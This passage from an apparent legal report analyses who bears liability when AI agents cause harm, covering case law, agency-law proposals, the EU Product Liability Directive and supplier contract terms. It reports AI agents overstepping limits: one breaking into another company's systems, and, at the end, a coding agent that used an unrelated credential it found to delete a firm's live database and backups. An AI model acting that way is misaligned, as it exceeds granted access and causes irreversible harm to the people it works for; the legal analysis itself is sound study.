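In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares, and it wrongly told him that he could claim the discount after travelling. The airline refused to pay and argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected that argument and awarded the customer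 C$650.88 in damages.

The airline's argument would have failed even if the chatbot had been human, because companies are generally liable for what their staff tell customers in the course of their work. The tribunal found that Air Canada itself had failed to take reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, so it didn't need to rely on vicarious liability. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, a note from the law firm Jones Walker, call it a straightforward case about misleading a consumer and add that it doesn't bind American courts. The decision is good evidence that judges will be reluctant to let a company blame its chatbot, but it doesn't settle whether a company that took reasonable care would be liable.

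*Mobley v. Workday* is a claim against a software supplier. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's recruitment software, and none hired him. He alleges that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. According to his complaint, one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggests that no person reviewed his application.

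American discrimination statutes cover employers and their agents. In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, let the main claims against Workday proceed on the theory that it was the employers' legal agent. The employers had allegedly delegated to Workday the traditional task of screening and rejecting applicants, and she saw no good reason to treat delegating to a company that uses software differently from delegating to a person. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which lets other applicants over 40 join. She did not decide in either ruling whether Workday's software discriminates.

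The legal agent in *Mobley* is Workday, a company that can consent to a contract and pay damages. This avoids the problem that software can do neither, and the same reasoning could apply to other suppliers that take over a whole function. However, it depends on the wording of the discrimination statutes, and a supplier that only sells a tool for the customer to run has a better defence than one that makes the decisions itself.

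### Four proposals for attribution

Kolt, Desai and Riedl, Gervais and Nay, and Yao all accept that an AI agent isn't a person, but they disagree about how much agency law can do.

Kolt uses it mainly to identify problems, such as AI agents that know things their users don't or that act on vague instructions. He would allocate liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. In the wholesaler's case, this points to both the supplier, which designed a purchasing tool without a second price source, and the wholesaler, which could have put a cap on the tool. These considerations are sensible for a legislator but less helpful to a judge with two defendants blaming each other, because the party that could most easily have prevented the harm may not be the one with the money.

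Desai and Riedl would rather solve the problems in software. They treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid. They point out that an AI agent can't complete an online purchase unless the seller's system cooperates, so that system could refuse to deal until the AI agent identified its principal and the limits of its authority. This would be more reliable than asking a human legal agent, who might lie. They would also train AI agents to avoid conflicts of interest and to explain their actions, so that users can prevent or reverse mistakes.

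This would work well for a shop's checkout page. It's less reassuring in the Davos case, where the AI agent negotiated its deal with a person. A seller also has little reason to make its system reject a buyer who offers too much, so the wholesaler needs a limit on its own side.

For Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, the obstacle is intent, and they think courts can overcome it. The law has long inferred intent from conduct and attributed it to companies, which have no minds either. Lee and colleagues set out the five factors that Gervais and Nay would use to decide whether to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose:

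- how far the system went beyond what a person had directed;
- whether it kept pursuing a goal despite obstacles;
- whether its design encouraged people to rely on it;
- whether anyone can explain or reconstruct what it did;
- where it was operating, and whether the people affected were vulnerable.

The system itself wouldn't be liable. Gervais and Nay write, "The AI is the means of attribution, not its target." They conclude that this approach has the practical effects of legal personhood without giving software rights.

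The factors aren't yet a legal test, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. They also address intent, which many claimants don't need to prove, since negligence doesn't require it and contract law looks mostly at what a party appeared to agree to. They could matter more where a contract lifts a liability cap only for wilful misconduct. If a court attributed an AI agent's persistence to the company that ran it, the cap might no longer apply, even though nobody at the company knew what was happening. A supplier would object, with some justification, that this extends a clause about deliberate wrongdoing to unpredictable software.

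Yao offers the most detailed method. A court would examine the log and ask four questions about the harmful step:

1. Had a person set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of smaller goals or tool calls connect that goal to the step?
3. Was the step within the permissions that the AI agent had?
4. Did it do something high-risk, such as spending a large sum or affecting a third party, without asking for confirmation?

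If the step was an unauthorised way of reaching the user's goal, Yao would apply the rule for independent contractors. A client who asks only for a result isn't usually liable for the torts of a contractor who chooses the method. If the AI agent abandoned the user's goal for another, Yao would compare it to an employee on a "frolic", the traditional term for leaving the employer's work to do something of one's own. The user would then not be liable, and the developer would face strict liability for a defective design.

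Yao puts the Davos sponsorship in the first group because it was a means of getting Heyneman to the event. Liability might then fall on the developer, tool provider or deployer if the system had no spending cap or confirmation step. Heyneman might share the blame if he had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to make contracts.

The method lets a court examine records instead of minds, which is an advantage, but the contractor rule fits the Davos case poorly. That rule decides who pays for torts, and a contractor can still bind a client to a deal, as independent brokers routinely do. The businessman wanted his 24,000 francs, and a court couldn't tell whether Heyneman had agreed to pay by asking whether he controlled the AI agent's methods.

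If a user who exercises less control is less likely to be liable, users have an incentive to give the AI agent a vague goal and leave it unsupervised. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who warns that operators could avoid liability by failing to control their AI programs. To address this, Yao argues that developers should have to build in confirmation steps, spending caps and reliable logs, and that a court can draw inferences against whoever controlled an incomplete log. Yao concedes that people may get used to confirmation requests and stop paying attention, as most of the testers in Anthropic's coding study seem to have done.

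### The objection from loyalty, consent and sanctions

The anonymous position paper *Agents Aren't Agents* argues that borrowing from agency law is misleading. Agency law is designed for people who are tempted to put themselves first and who fear losing money, work or reputation if they do. An AI agent has none of these to lose. It also takes direction from several parties. One company trains the model, another may host it, a third writes the standing instructions, and the user gives instructions last. The developer's instructions usually override the user's, so the AI agent can't give the user undivided loyalty.

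*AI Agents are not ready* extends the argument to four duties of a legal agent (loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience) and holds that current AI agents cannot fulfil any of them.

Riedl and Desai describe a shopping AI agent that finds the same item at $425 and $450 and chooses the more expensive one because the company behind the agent has an arrangement with the seller. A human legal agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. The AI agent's user may never learn that the cheaper offer existed.

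This is a good reason not to tell users that their AI agent owes them the loyalty of a lawyer or broker, but a much weaker objection to treating the agent's acts as theirs. The rules on apparent authority exist largely to protect outsiders, and they can do so even when the legal agent was disloyal. A purchasing manager who takes bribes can still bind her employer to a seller who knew nothing about them. Similarly, the grower's claim against the wholesaler doesn't depend on whether the AI agent was loyal, had consented to anything or feared punishment.

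The objection matters more between the wholesaler and its supplier. *Agents Aren't Agents* concludes that the only plausible legal agent, if there is one, is the company that provides the service, which would take full responsibility for what its AI agents do. That's close to the theory in *Mobley*. Under this theory, the supplier would owe the wholesaler a duty of loyalty and have enough assets to be worth suing. But the parties can modify many of a legal agent's duties by contract, and the paper warns that providers often use their standard terms to narrow customers' remedies. A supplier that expects courts to call it a legal agent will presumably disclaim that status in its terms.

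## When liability does not depend on fault

A supplier can disclaim being its customer's legal agent and promise to pay only for losses that its negligence causes, but neither term protects it against every claim. Some laws impose strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault, and some of those laws override the contract. Before relying on a fault-based clause, a supplier or deployer should check whether such a law covers the people its AI agent might harm.

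For AI agents, the main one is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), better known as the Product Liability Directive, which replaces a law from 1985. A claimant needs a yes to each of these questions:

1. Is the AI agent a product that the Directive covers?
2. Is the claimant a human being and not a company?
3. Is the loss of a kind that the Directive covers?
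4. Was the AI agent defective?
5. Did the defect cause the loss?

A claimant who fails on any of them must rely on negligence, contract or another national rule instead. The second and third are worth checking first because they are quick to answer and rule out most disputes between businesses.

### Software as a product

The Directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a laptop, comes inside a machine or reaches the customer as an online service. Lawyers had argued for years about whether it was one under the old law. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody developed or supplied it commercially, but a supplier that builds a free model into an AI agent it sells is liable for the model's defects.

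Several companies may be liable for one AI agent. A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand counts as its manufacturer, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains. The developer of the underlying model can also be liable, as the maker of a defective component. The injured person can claim the full amount from either. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also claim from the agent's importer.

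A deployer that only uses an AI agent it bought isn't normally a manufacturer. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, goes further and suggests that a business doesn't become a manufacturer by using software only internally. That seems right for a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT, but less certain for a business that builds its own tools. The Directive's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, and the Directive covers products that a business puts into use without selling them. A hospital that builds an AI agent to manage patients' doses could therefore be liable as its manufacturer.

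The Directive covers products that reach the market or go into use from 9 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", and the old law covers only products from before that date, so neither law would have covered a product launched on 9 December. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the wording to "after 8 December" to include that day.

An older AI agent can come under the new law if an update, or its own continuous learning, changes it substantially. Product safety rules sometimes define what is substantial. Where they don't, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer didn't foresee in its first risk assessment, and must create or increase a hazard. A supplier's switch to a much more capable model in 2027 may well meet that test.

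### Where the Directive applies

The directive takes effect through national laws, which all 27 EU member states must pass by 9 December 2026. By late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve more had draft laws and seven had taken first steps. The firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

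Germany has since followed with a law, passed by its parliament in October, that applies from 9 December and covers apps, cloud services and AI (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Austria's government still hadn't put a bill before parliament as of 4 December, according to Januschewsky. CMS's *Transposition Time* points out that Northern Ireland also has to implement the Directive, although the rest of the UK does not.

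Someone injured in a country that misses the deadline generally can't enforce the Directive directly against a company. Courts there must interpret their existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, and the injured person may have a claim against the state for the delay.

### Who can claim, and for what

Only human beings can claim, and only for:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
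- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property they use exclusively for work;
- destruction or corruption of data that they don't use for professional purposes.

The Directive does not cover purely financial loss. A claimant can recover wages lost because of an injury, but not money that an AI agent spent or sent to the wrong person. In October 2026, ActuIA reports, JPMorgan Chase warned customers that they would bear the losses if they gave their login details to an AI agent. Those customers would not be able to recover their money under the Directive.

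The food wholesaler therefore fails the second question because it is a company, and the third because its $1.35 million loss is purely financial. A sole trader with the same loss would pass the second but still fail the third. The Directive does not cover purely financial business losses, so the wholesaler's claim against its supplier still depends on the fault-based clause and is limited by the $120,000 cap.

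The Directive would do little for anyone harmed by Alice's assistant. Z can't claim because it is a company, and only individuals can claim under the Directive. The people whose documents leaked are individuals, but the Directive doesn't cover the money they lost to identity thieves, and it doesn't treat leaked data as destroyed data. They may have claims under data protection law. If the assistant had deleted their family photographs instead, they could have claimed the cost of restoring them, unless they had a free back-up.

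The Directive does much more for an injured consumer. Suppose Ben buys an AI agent to run his home. One night it overheats the water tank, deletes his private photographs to free up storage and signs him up to an electricity contract that costs €1,500 too much. In the morning the water scalds him, which costs him €6,000 in lost wages and medical bills, and he spends €400 recovering the photographs.

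| Question | The wholesaler | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Is the AI agent a product? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the claimant a human being? | No | Yes |
| Does the Directive cover the loss? | No, it is purely financial | Yes for €6,400, no for the €1,500 |
| Was the AI agent defective? | No need to ask | Very probably, since it overheated the water |
| Can the contract limit the claim? | Yes | No |

Ben may also recover for pain and suffering, if his national law allows it.

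The new law drops the €500 of property damage that claimants previously had to bear themselves, which matters for software that repeats its mistakes. If an AI agent did €40 of damage in each of 10,000 homes, the old threshold would have ruled out every claim, but the new law could allow claims totaling €400,000.

### What makes an AI agent defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The test concerns safety, not performance, so an AI agent isn't defective merely because it is bad at finding bargains. The court considers the product's foreseeable use, what other products it will interact with and whether it can keep learning. The claimant doesn't have to show that anyone was careless.

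Under the Directive's recitals, which explain how to read it, a company that designs a product, including software, that can act unexpectedly should still answer for any harm that results. In a negligence case, the company behind Alice's assistant could argue that nobody would have foreseen a break-in over a class booking. That argument would be much weaker against a claim under the Directive.

Human approval also protects manufacturers less than it does in negligence. According to the recitals, a user's loss of concentration can be part of a product's foreseeable use, and warnings can't make an unsafe product safe. If Ben's AI agent was safe only if he read his eightieth approval request of the day carefully, a court could find it defective. His own carelessness could still reduce or eliminate his compensation.

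A third party's carelessness can't reduce the compensation that the manufacturer of a defective AI agent owes. Suppose Ben's landlord runs the agent, and one of the landlord's employees approves a dangerous temperature that harms Ben. The manufacturer still owes Ben full compensation, and would have to seek a contribution from the landlord afterwards.

This liability is less strict than it sounds, because a court deciding how much safety people can expect from a design may well consider which safer designs were available. It would ask a similar question in negligence. Ben still benefits because he doesn't need to trace the manufacturer's mistake to a particular person or meeting.

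### Evidence and presumptions

Ben still has to prove the defect, his loss and the link between them. If he presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The manufacturer may have to compile material that doesn't yet exist in usable form, such as a readable account of the AI agent's log. Courts can protect the manufacturer's trade secrets. According to Reed Smith, the Belgian government has acknowledged that these disclosure rules go further than Belgium's existing ones.

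The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, which can include a rule that it must keep a log;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. (The example in the recitals is a glass bottle that explodes.)

If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused it.

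A further presumption applies in technically difficult cases. If Ben faces excessive difficulties even after disclosure, he needs to show only that a defect, or its link with his injury, is likely. The recitals mention claimants who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system, and Ben doesn't have to explain what makes those workings difficult to describe. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions. Reed Smith points out that the Finnish and Swedish drafts use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties", and that this language may not be compatible with the Directive.

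These rules address much of the IMDA working group's concern about proving what went wrong inside an AI agent, but only for people like Ben.

### Defences and contract terms

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the defect probably didn't exist when the product reached the market. It can't use this defence if the defect came from software, updates or missing safety updates within its control. Most suppliers can change their AI agents at any time, so they will rarely be able to use this defence.

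The "development risk" defence is more promising. The manufacturer must prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while the product was under the manufacturer's control. A supplier might argue that no test could have revealed a particular odd failure of a large language model. A court could reply that everyone knew such models fail oddly, and that the defect was the lack of a temperature limit in ordinary code. Member states can exclude this defence in some circumstances. Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it for most products.

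Under the Directive, neither a contract nor national law can limit or exclude liability to the injured person. A twelve-month fee cap in Ben's terms of service would not affect his claim for the scald.

Businesses can still decide among themselves who ultimately pays, so the supplier may owe Ben compensation without fault while its contract with the model's developer makes the developer pay only for negligence, up to a cap. The supplier should check both contracts together. If a small software company made the defective component, the supplier may have waived its right to recover compensation from that company, which the Directive expressly allows.

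### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that fall outside product liability. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, although people often describe the directive as strict liability for AI. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk AI and, under certain conditions, let courts presume that the defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. Companies could have used it as well as individuals, so it might have helped Z.

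The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. In its work programme for that year, it gave the lack of a foreseeable agreement as the reason. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes the withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

The argument resumed after AI agents broke into other companies' systems in 2026. In October, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability act. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. But the AI Act mainly regulates how companies build and use AI, and a fine from a regulator doesn't compensate Z.

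*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) raises another gap with supporters of new rules, which concerns accidents before launch. A manufacturer has a defence under the Product Liability Directive if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. An AI agent that escapes from a test may therefore fall outside the Directive even if it injures someone.

### The Automated Vehicles Act 2024

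Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat, called the "user-in-charge", generally can't be guilty of an offence, such as speeding, because of how an authorised car drives itself. A company called the "authorised self-driving entity", often the carmaker or software developer, is responsible for how the car drives and faces regulatory penalties if it fails to meet that responsibility.

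The user-in-charge must be fit to drive and ready to take over when the car signals. The car must give them enough time to do so and must handle the situation safely if they don't respond. They become responsible for the driving only when that time runs out or they take control, a protection the safety driver in the Uber crash did not have.

The Act mostly concerns criminal and regulatory responsibility. The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 covers compensation. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim without proof of fault and can then claim from whoever was responsible.

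Most of the 2024 Act depends on further regulations. The government has aimed to bring the full system, including the user-in-charge's immunity, into force in the second half of 2027. It decided to introduce the permits for driverless taxi and bus services earlier, with pilots planned from spring 2026. The insurers' liability under the 2018 Act has been in force since April 2021, but only for vehicles the government has recognised as self-driving.

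Several features would carry over to AI agents. A law or contract could make one company responsible for the AI agent while it works alone, and could define when responsibility passes to a person. That person would need a clear warning and a minimum time to respond, and the agent would need a safe default if they didn't respond. Under such a rule, the clerk with sixteen seconds per order would never become responsible. Paying the victim first and settling recovery claims afterwards would also work for software. The Act restricts marketing that confuses people about whether a car can drive itself, and a similar restriction would work for AI agents, since their suppliers also make vague promises about human oversight.

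The approval system would be harder to copy. Cars have number plates, compulsory insurance and one well-understood task, and the Act measures their safety against careful and competent human drivers. No equivalent benchmark exists for an assistant that can do almost anything in a browser.

### Escaping water and wild animals

Courts imposed strict liability long before software existed. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a mill owner hired contractors to build a reservoir, and the water burst through old mine shafts into a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner hadn't been careless, but he was still liable because he had brought onto his land something likely to do damage if it escaped.

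An AI agent that leaves the systems it is supposed to use and enters Z's servers has escaped in much the same sense. But English courts have since limited the rule to exceptionally dangerous and unusual uses of land, and it protects neighbouring land rather than money, so a judge would have to extend it considerably to cover Z.

Wild animals are a closer comparison because they act on their own. In *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), a dog frightened a circus elephant, which knocked down a booth and injured a woman inside. The circus was liable even though the elephant was tame, because elephants as a species are dangerous. England's Animals Act 1971 keeps this rule. For species that aren't classed as dangerous, such as dogs, the keeper's liability depends partly on what they knew about the animal.

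Legislators could make the same distinction. They could treat all AI agents with certain powers as dangerous, however well they have behaved, or impose strict liability only once a deployer knows that its AI agent has a harmful tendency. Either way, the analogy puts liability on the keeper, so Alice would have to pay for the break-in even though she didn't design the assistant and had told it to ask first.

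### The case for and against wider strict liability

Supporters of liability without fault argue first that it would compensate Z. If everyone took care, negligence law leaves the loss with Z, which gained nothing from the assistant. A supplier can spread that cost across all its customers through its prices or insurance.

Strict liability can also improve incentives when fault is hard to prove. If the losses in the earlier spending-limit example fell on strangers, the limit would still cost $20,000 a year and reduce the expected loss from $27,000 to $1,020.

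| Rule | Supplier's expected cost with the limit | Supplier's expected cost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, if victims can always prove fault | $20,000 | $27,000 |
| Negligence, if victims can prove fault half the time | $20,000 | $13,500 |
| Strict liability | $21,020 | $27,000 |

If victims can always prove fault, both rules give the supplier a reason to install the limit, and they differ only in who bears the remaining $1,020. If victims succeed half the time, the supplier spends less under negligence by leaving the limit out. Installing it becomes cheaper under negligence only if victims succeed more than about 74% of the time.

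The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1980 that liability for negligence encourages people to take care but doesn't make them pay for accidents that happen despite that care, so they may engage in too much of a risky activity. Under strict liability, a supplier would have to consider whether an AI agent should make 3,000 unattended decisions a day at all.

Opponents worry that liability would have no clear limit. One faulty update could affect every customer on the same night, and purely financial losses spread from one business to the next. The American judge Benjamin Cardozo warned in 1931 against liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". A single faulty update could also bankrupt a small supplier, leaving its victims with little compensation. These concerns are a strong argument against unlimited liability for financial loss, but a weaker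 one against liability for injuries like Ben's.

If the supplier always paid, users would also have less reason to be careful. The wholesaler, for example, would have little reason to set a spending limit. The Directive allows careless victims' claims to be reduced, which solves part of this problem. That doesn't help when a careless deployer harms a stranger, so the supplier also needs a way to recover what it paid from the deployer.

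Under strict liability, careful and careless firms both pay after an accident, but the careless firm pays more over time because it has more accidents. In the example, it pays $27,000 a year and the careful firm pays $1,020. The objection that strict liability treats the two alike is therefore only partly right. But lower payments over time do little to help a careful new supplier that has its one accident in its first month.

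### Capped and high-risk schemes

Legislators can choose a rule between negligence and unlimited strict liability. The European Parliament formally asked the Commission for a civil liability regime for AI, according to a Council of the European Union document. Parliament's 2020 draft would have made operators of high-risk AI strictly liable, with compulsory insurance and caps of €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and some financial losses. Operators of other AI would have had to show they weren't at fault.

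Liability caps make the risk easier to insure, but they suit a single accident better than a mistake that software repeats. If an AI agent cost 10,000 people €500 each, a €1 million cap would limit their compensation to €100 each.

A high-risk list has a different weakness. It would probably include medical diagnosis but not an assistant that books exercise classes, even though Alice's assistant did serious damage. Liability could instead depend on what an AI agent is capable of. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. That might cover the developer of Alice's assistant, whatever she had asked it to do, but not the wholesaler's AI agent, which lost $1.35 million by placing ordinary orders.

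## Finding the losses that a standard contract leaves uncovered

The food wholesaler can't use the Product Liability Directive, so what it recovers for the 900 wrong orders depends on its contract with the supplier of the AI agent. In a standard software contract, seven terms apply to a claim like this, roughly in this order: the warranty, the "as is" disclaimer, the duty to review outputs, the fault trigger, the excluded losses, the liability cap and the indemnity. The specimen clause contains only a fault trigger, a cap and a duty to review.

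*Spotlight on Agentic AI*, by the English law firm Bristows, reports that many suppliers still start from their standard contracts and add a few terms about AI agents.

### The warranty and the "as is" disclaimer

A software warranty is usually a promise that the product will work as its documentation describes. In the May 2025 version of its agreement for business customers, OpenAI promises that its services will "conform in all material respects with the Documentation". That promise was useful when a person acted on the output, because the customer mainly needed the software to run and the person supplied the judgement. The wholesaler's AI agent could have met the same standard all night while paying too much for everything, because it read a feed, chose sellers and placed orders, as its manual presumably described.

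Faegre Drinker's *Moving from Generative AI to AI Agents* (2026) points out that service levels typically cover only whether the software is available. An AI agent can overpay for four hours and still meet a service level of that kind. English law also implies a promise to use reasonable care and skill, which contracts often replace with "good industry practice". According to Bristows, both standards concern how the supplier develops and runs the agent, and neither is likely to guarantee that the agent's actions will be correct.

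An "as is" disclaimer then removes most of what a customer might have read into the warranty. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers take the services and outputs "as is", with no promise that they are accurate, complete or error-free. Those terms are reasonable for a draft letter that somebody will read and correct. But Faegre Drinker argues that an AI agent's output is the accurate completion of a whole process. The supplier is therefore disclaiming what the customer is paying for.

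### Who must review, and who answers for the act

Anthropic leaves its customers to judge how much review they need. Before using or sharing outputs, they must evaluate whether the outputs suit their use, "including where human review is appropriate". Cognition sells an AI agent for programming, and its *Enterprise Terms of Service* contain almost the same words. A deployer can therefore take on a review duty that was designed for generated text and that nobody has adapted to software that acts.

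OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, include a section on agentic features. Users are responsible for the actions these features take and for any transactions. They must also provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes setting limits and reviewing actions. The service terms override the customer's main agreement if the two conflict, so a customer that has negotiated better cover should check which document prevails.

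Anysphere's *Terms of Service*, which cover the programming tool Cursor, say that the tool may include a feature that runs code "without manual review or confirmation". A user who switches it on accepts every risk, including outages and data loss, and is "solely responsible for any impact". This term is harsh but clear, because a deployer that reads it knows that it bears these risks. The wholesaler's position is arguably worse, because it promised to review every order, which would have taken 12.5 people.

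Some suppliers go further. PromptArmor's *Vendors are Deflecting Liability for Anything 'AI'* quotes terms in which Docker, a maker of software tools, disclaims liability for an AI agent's actions "regardless of whether such actions were authorized, anticipated, or foreseeable". Docker's customers must also cover third-party claims arising from those actions. PromptArmor sells alerts about changes like these, so it has an interest in making them sound alarming, but the quoted wording is alarming on its own.

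A few suppliers accept more than the usual risk. By PromptArmor's reading, Splunk, which sells log-analysis software, remains liable for defects in its AI features and for its own gross negligence, though it still expects customers to review and approve what the AI does. Suppliers can also pay for outside backing to make a stronger promise. GARP (2025), an association of risk managers, describes a performance guarantee that AI suppliers can offer their customers, provided by the insurer Armilla and backed by a group of reinsurers.

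### The fault trigger and the excluded losses

The specimen clause at least makes the supplier pay for loss that its negligence causes. Anthropic's terms contain no such promise, and their limits on liability expressly apply to negligence. A customer on terms like these needs a basis for its claim in the general law before it can argue about how much the contract lets it recover.

Fault was a sensible trigger for liability when a bug was the supplier's mistake and a bad purchase was the customer's. If an AI agent makes the purchase, a bad one may be neither party's mistake. Bristows warns that a customer will find it very difficult to show a breach if the supplier followed defensible processes, and would still have to prove causation.

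Even if the wholesaler proves negligence, the contract may exclude certain kinds of loss, usually lost profits, lost data and anything "indirect" or "consequential". When a person acted on the output, these exclusions protected the supplier from the results of decisions it couldn't see. For example, a firm that sold a price report didn't know whether a customer would buy one lorryload or a hundred after reading it. An AI agent makes the purchase itself. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) argues that the standard exclusions rule out claims for the losses that a defective AI agent is most likely to cause, such as lost profits from a mispriced product or the loss of a deleted database.

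The wholesaler overpaid by $1.35 million, which looks like direct loss. The supplier could argue that the wholesaler resold the lettuce and merely made less profit on it. Anthropic also excludes "anticipated savings", and a supplier with similar wording might claim that the wholesaler lost a saving it had anticipated from buying cheaply. A court would probably be sceptical, since almost any wasted money reduces somebody's profit. The supplier would have a much better argument if the AI agent had failed to order anything and the wholesaler had lost sales.

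### What the cap returns

Even without any exclusion, the cap of $120,000 returns only 8.9% of the loss. The exclusion removes losses from the claim, and the cap then limits what is left, so the two terms interact in a slightly surprising way:

| Share of the loss that the exclusion removes | Loss left | Supplier pays | Share of the $1.35 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,350,000 | $120,000 | 8.9% |
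| Half | $675,000 | $120,000 | 8.9% |
| 95% | $67,500 | $67,500 | 5% |
| All | $0 | $0 | 0% |

The exclusion makes no difference until it removes about 91% of the loss. So a wholesaler with limited bargaining power should usually focus on negotiating the cap, unless the exclusion might cover nearly all of its potential loss.

A cap of one year's fees never matched customers' losses precisely, but it was less unrealistic when a person acted on each output and would probably stop after a few bad ones. Losses from the wholesaler's AI agent reached the cap after its first 80 wrong orders, in a little over 21 minutes. The agent then kept buying for more than three and a half hours at the wholesaler's expense. With the aggregate limit described earlier, the wholesaler would have lost $51,000, and the cap wouldn't have affected how much it could recover.

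Small differences in wording can change the cap considerably. The trade publication Reworked reports that the major providers typically cap damages at the preceding 12 months' fees. Anthropic and OpenAI count the fees the customer has *paid* in that period, whereas the specimen clause counts the fees *payable* for a year. If the wholesaler paid monthly and the loss occurred after two months, a cap based on fees paid would be $20,000, or 1.5% of the loss. This is bad for the customer because a new AI agent is probably more likely to go wrong than one that has run for a year. Anysphere caps damages at six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater, which would give the wholesaler at most $60,000.

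OpenAI's business agreement lifts the cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Anthropic's and Anysphere's limits have no such exception.

### Claims by the grower and other outsiders

Indemnities in AI contracts usually cover intellectual property claims, because the obvious risk with generated text and pictures was that someone would publish them and a copyright holder would object. Anthropic's customer indemnity covers only intellectual property claims.

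Clifford Chance gives other examples of how an AI agent can harm outsiders, including incorrect orders, biased rejections of job applicants and misleading information for a business's own customers. If the grower sued the wholesaler for the $70,000 due on 20 wrong orders, an intellectual property indemnity would not cover the claim. The $70,000 includes a $30,000 overpayment, which the wholesaler could claim as part of its own loss, but the same cap would apply.

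### The supplier between the developer and the customer

The wholesaler's supplier might want to offer more, but it is in the "squeezed middle" between its customers and the developer of the underlying model.

OpenAI's business agreement divides liability unevenly. A company that builds an application on OpenAI's services must indemnify OpenAI, without a cap, against outsiders' claims related to that application. So if the grower sued OpenAI over a purchasing AI agent, the company that built the agent would owe OpenAI the full cost. But if the model itself caused the loss through OpenAI's ordinary carelessness, OpenAI would owe that company no more than a year's fees. Anthropic requires less of its customers, who indemnify it against claims about the data they provide and about uses that break its rules.

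Suppose our supplier earns $6 million a year from 50 customers like the wholesaler and pays a developer $1 million a year for the model. A faulty update causes the same overnight losses for all 50 customers, $67.5 million in total. With the caps in place, the supplier could owe $6 million, its whole revenue for the year, and recover at most $1 million from the developer. Without the caps, it could owe the full $67.5 million, more than 11 times its annual revenue, and would go bankrupt.

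This is the best argument for the caps. Anthropic's customers agree that the limits are "an essential basis of the bargain", and Anysphere warns that it wouldn't offer its service on these terms without them. The supplier set its price of $120,000 assuming it would never owe the wholesaler more than that. If such a night has a 2% chance of happening each year and the supplier had to pay every time, raising the cap to $1.35 million would add $24,600 to its expected annual cost per customer, about a fifth of the fee. Many wholesalers would pay that much more for full cover, but an average is of little use to a supplier whose customers may all have such a night at once.

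The customer also chose the permissions. Under OpenAI's terms, users decide "what access, authority, and instructions" to give. The wholesaler allowed its AI agent to commit $6 million a day, and the supplier may not have known what the agent would buy.

That argument is weaker when the loss comes from the supplier's design. The wholesaler could control how much the AI agent spent, but it may have had no way to discover that the agent did not check its price feed against any other source. Clifford Chance points out that standard contracts give customers few rights to see logs or get an explanation of what happened.

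Faegre Drinker compares AI agents to outsourcing, where the contractor takes responsibility for its staff's performance through warranties, indemnities and service levels. The comparison is fair, but it also helps the supplier. A firm that outsourced the placing of 3,000 orders a day to people would expect the contractor to answer for their mistakes, but it would also pay far more than $120,000 a year.

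### Who bore the loss at PocketOS

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. The company's founder, Crane, gives his account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The AI agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a test environment when it had a problem with its login details. It looked for another credential, found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The deletion took nine seconds. PocketOS had created the credential to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete live data. The deletion also seemed to have erased the recent backups, and the latest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old.

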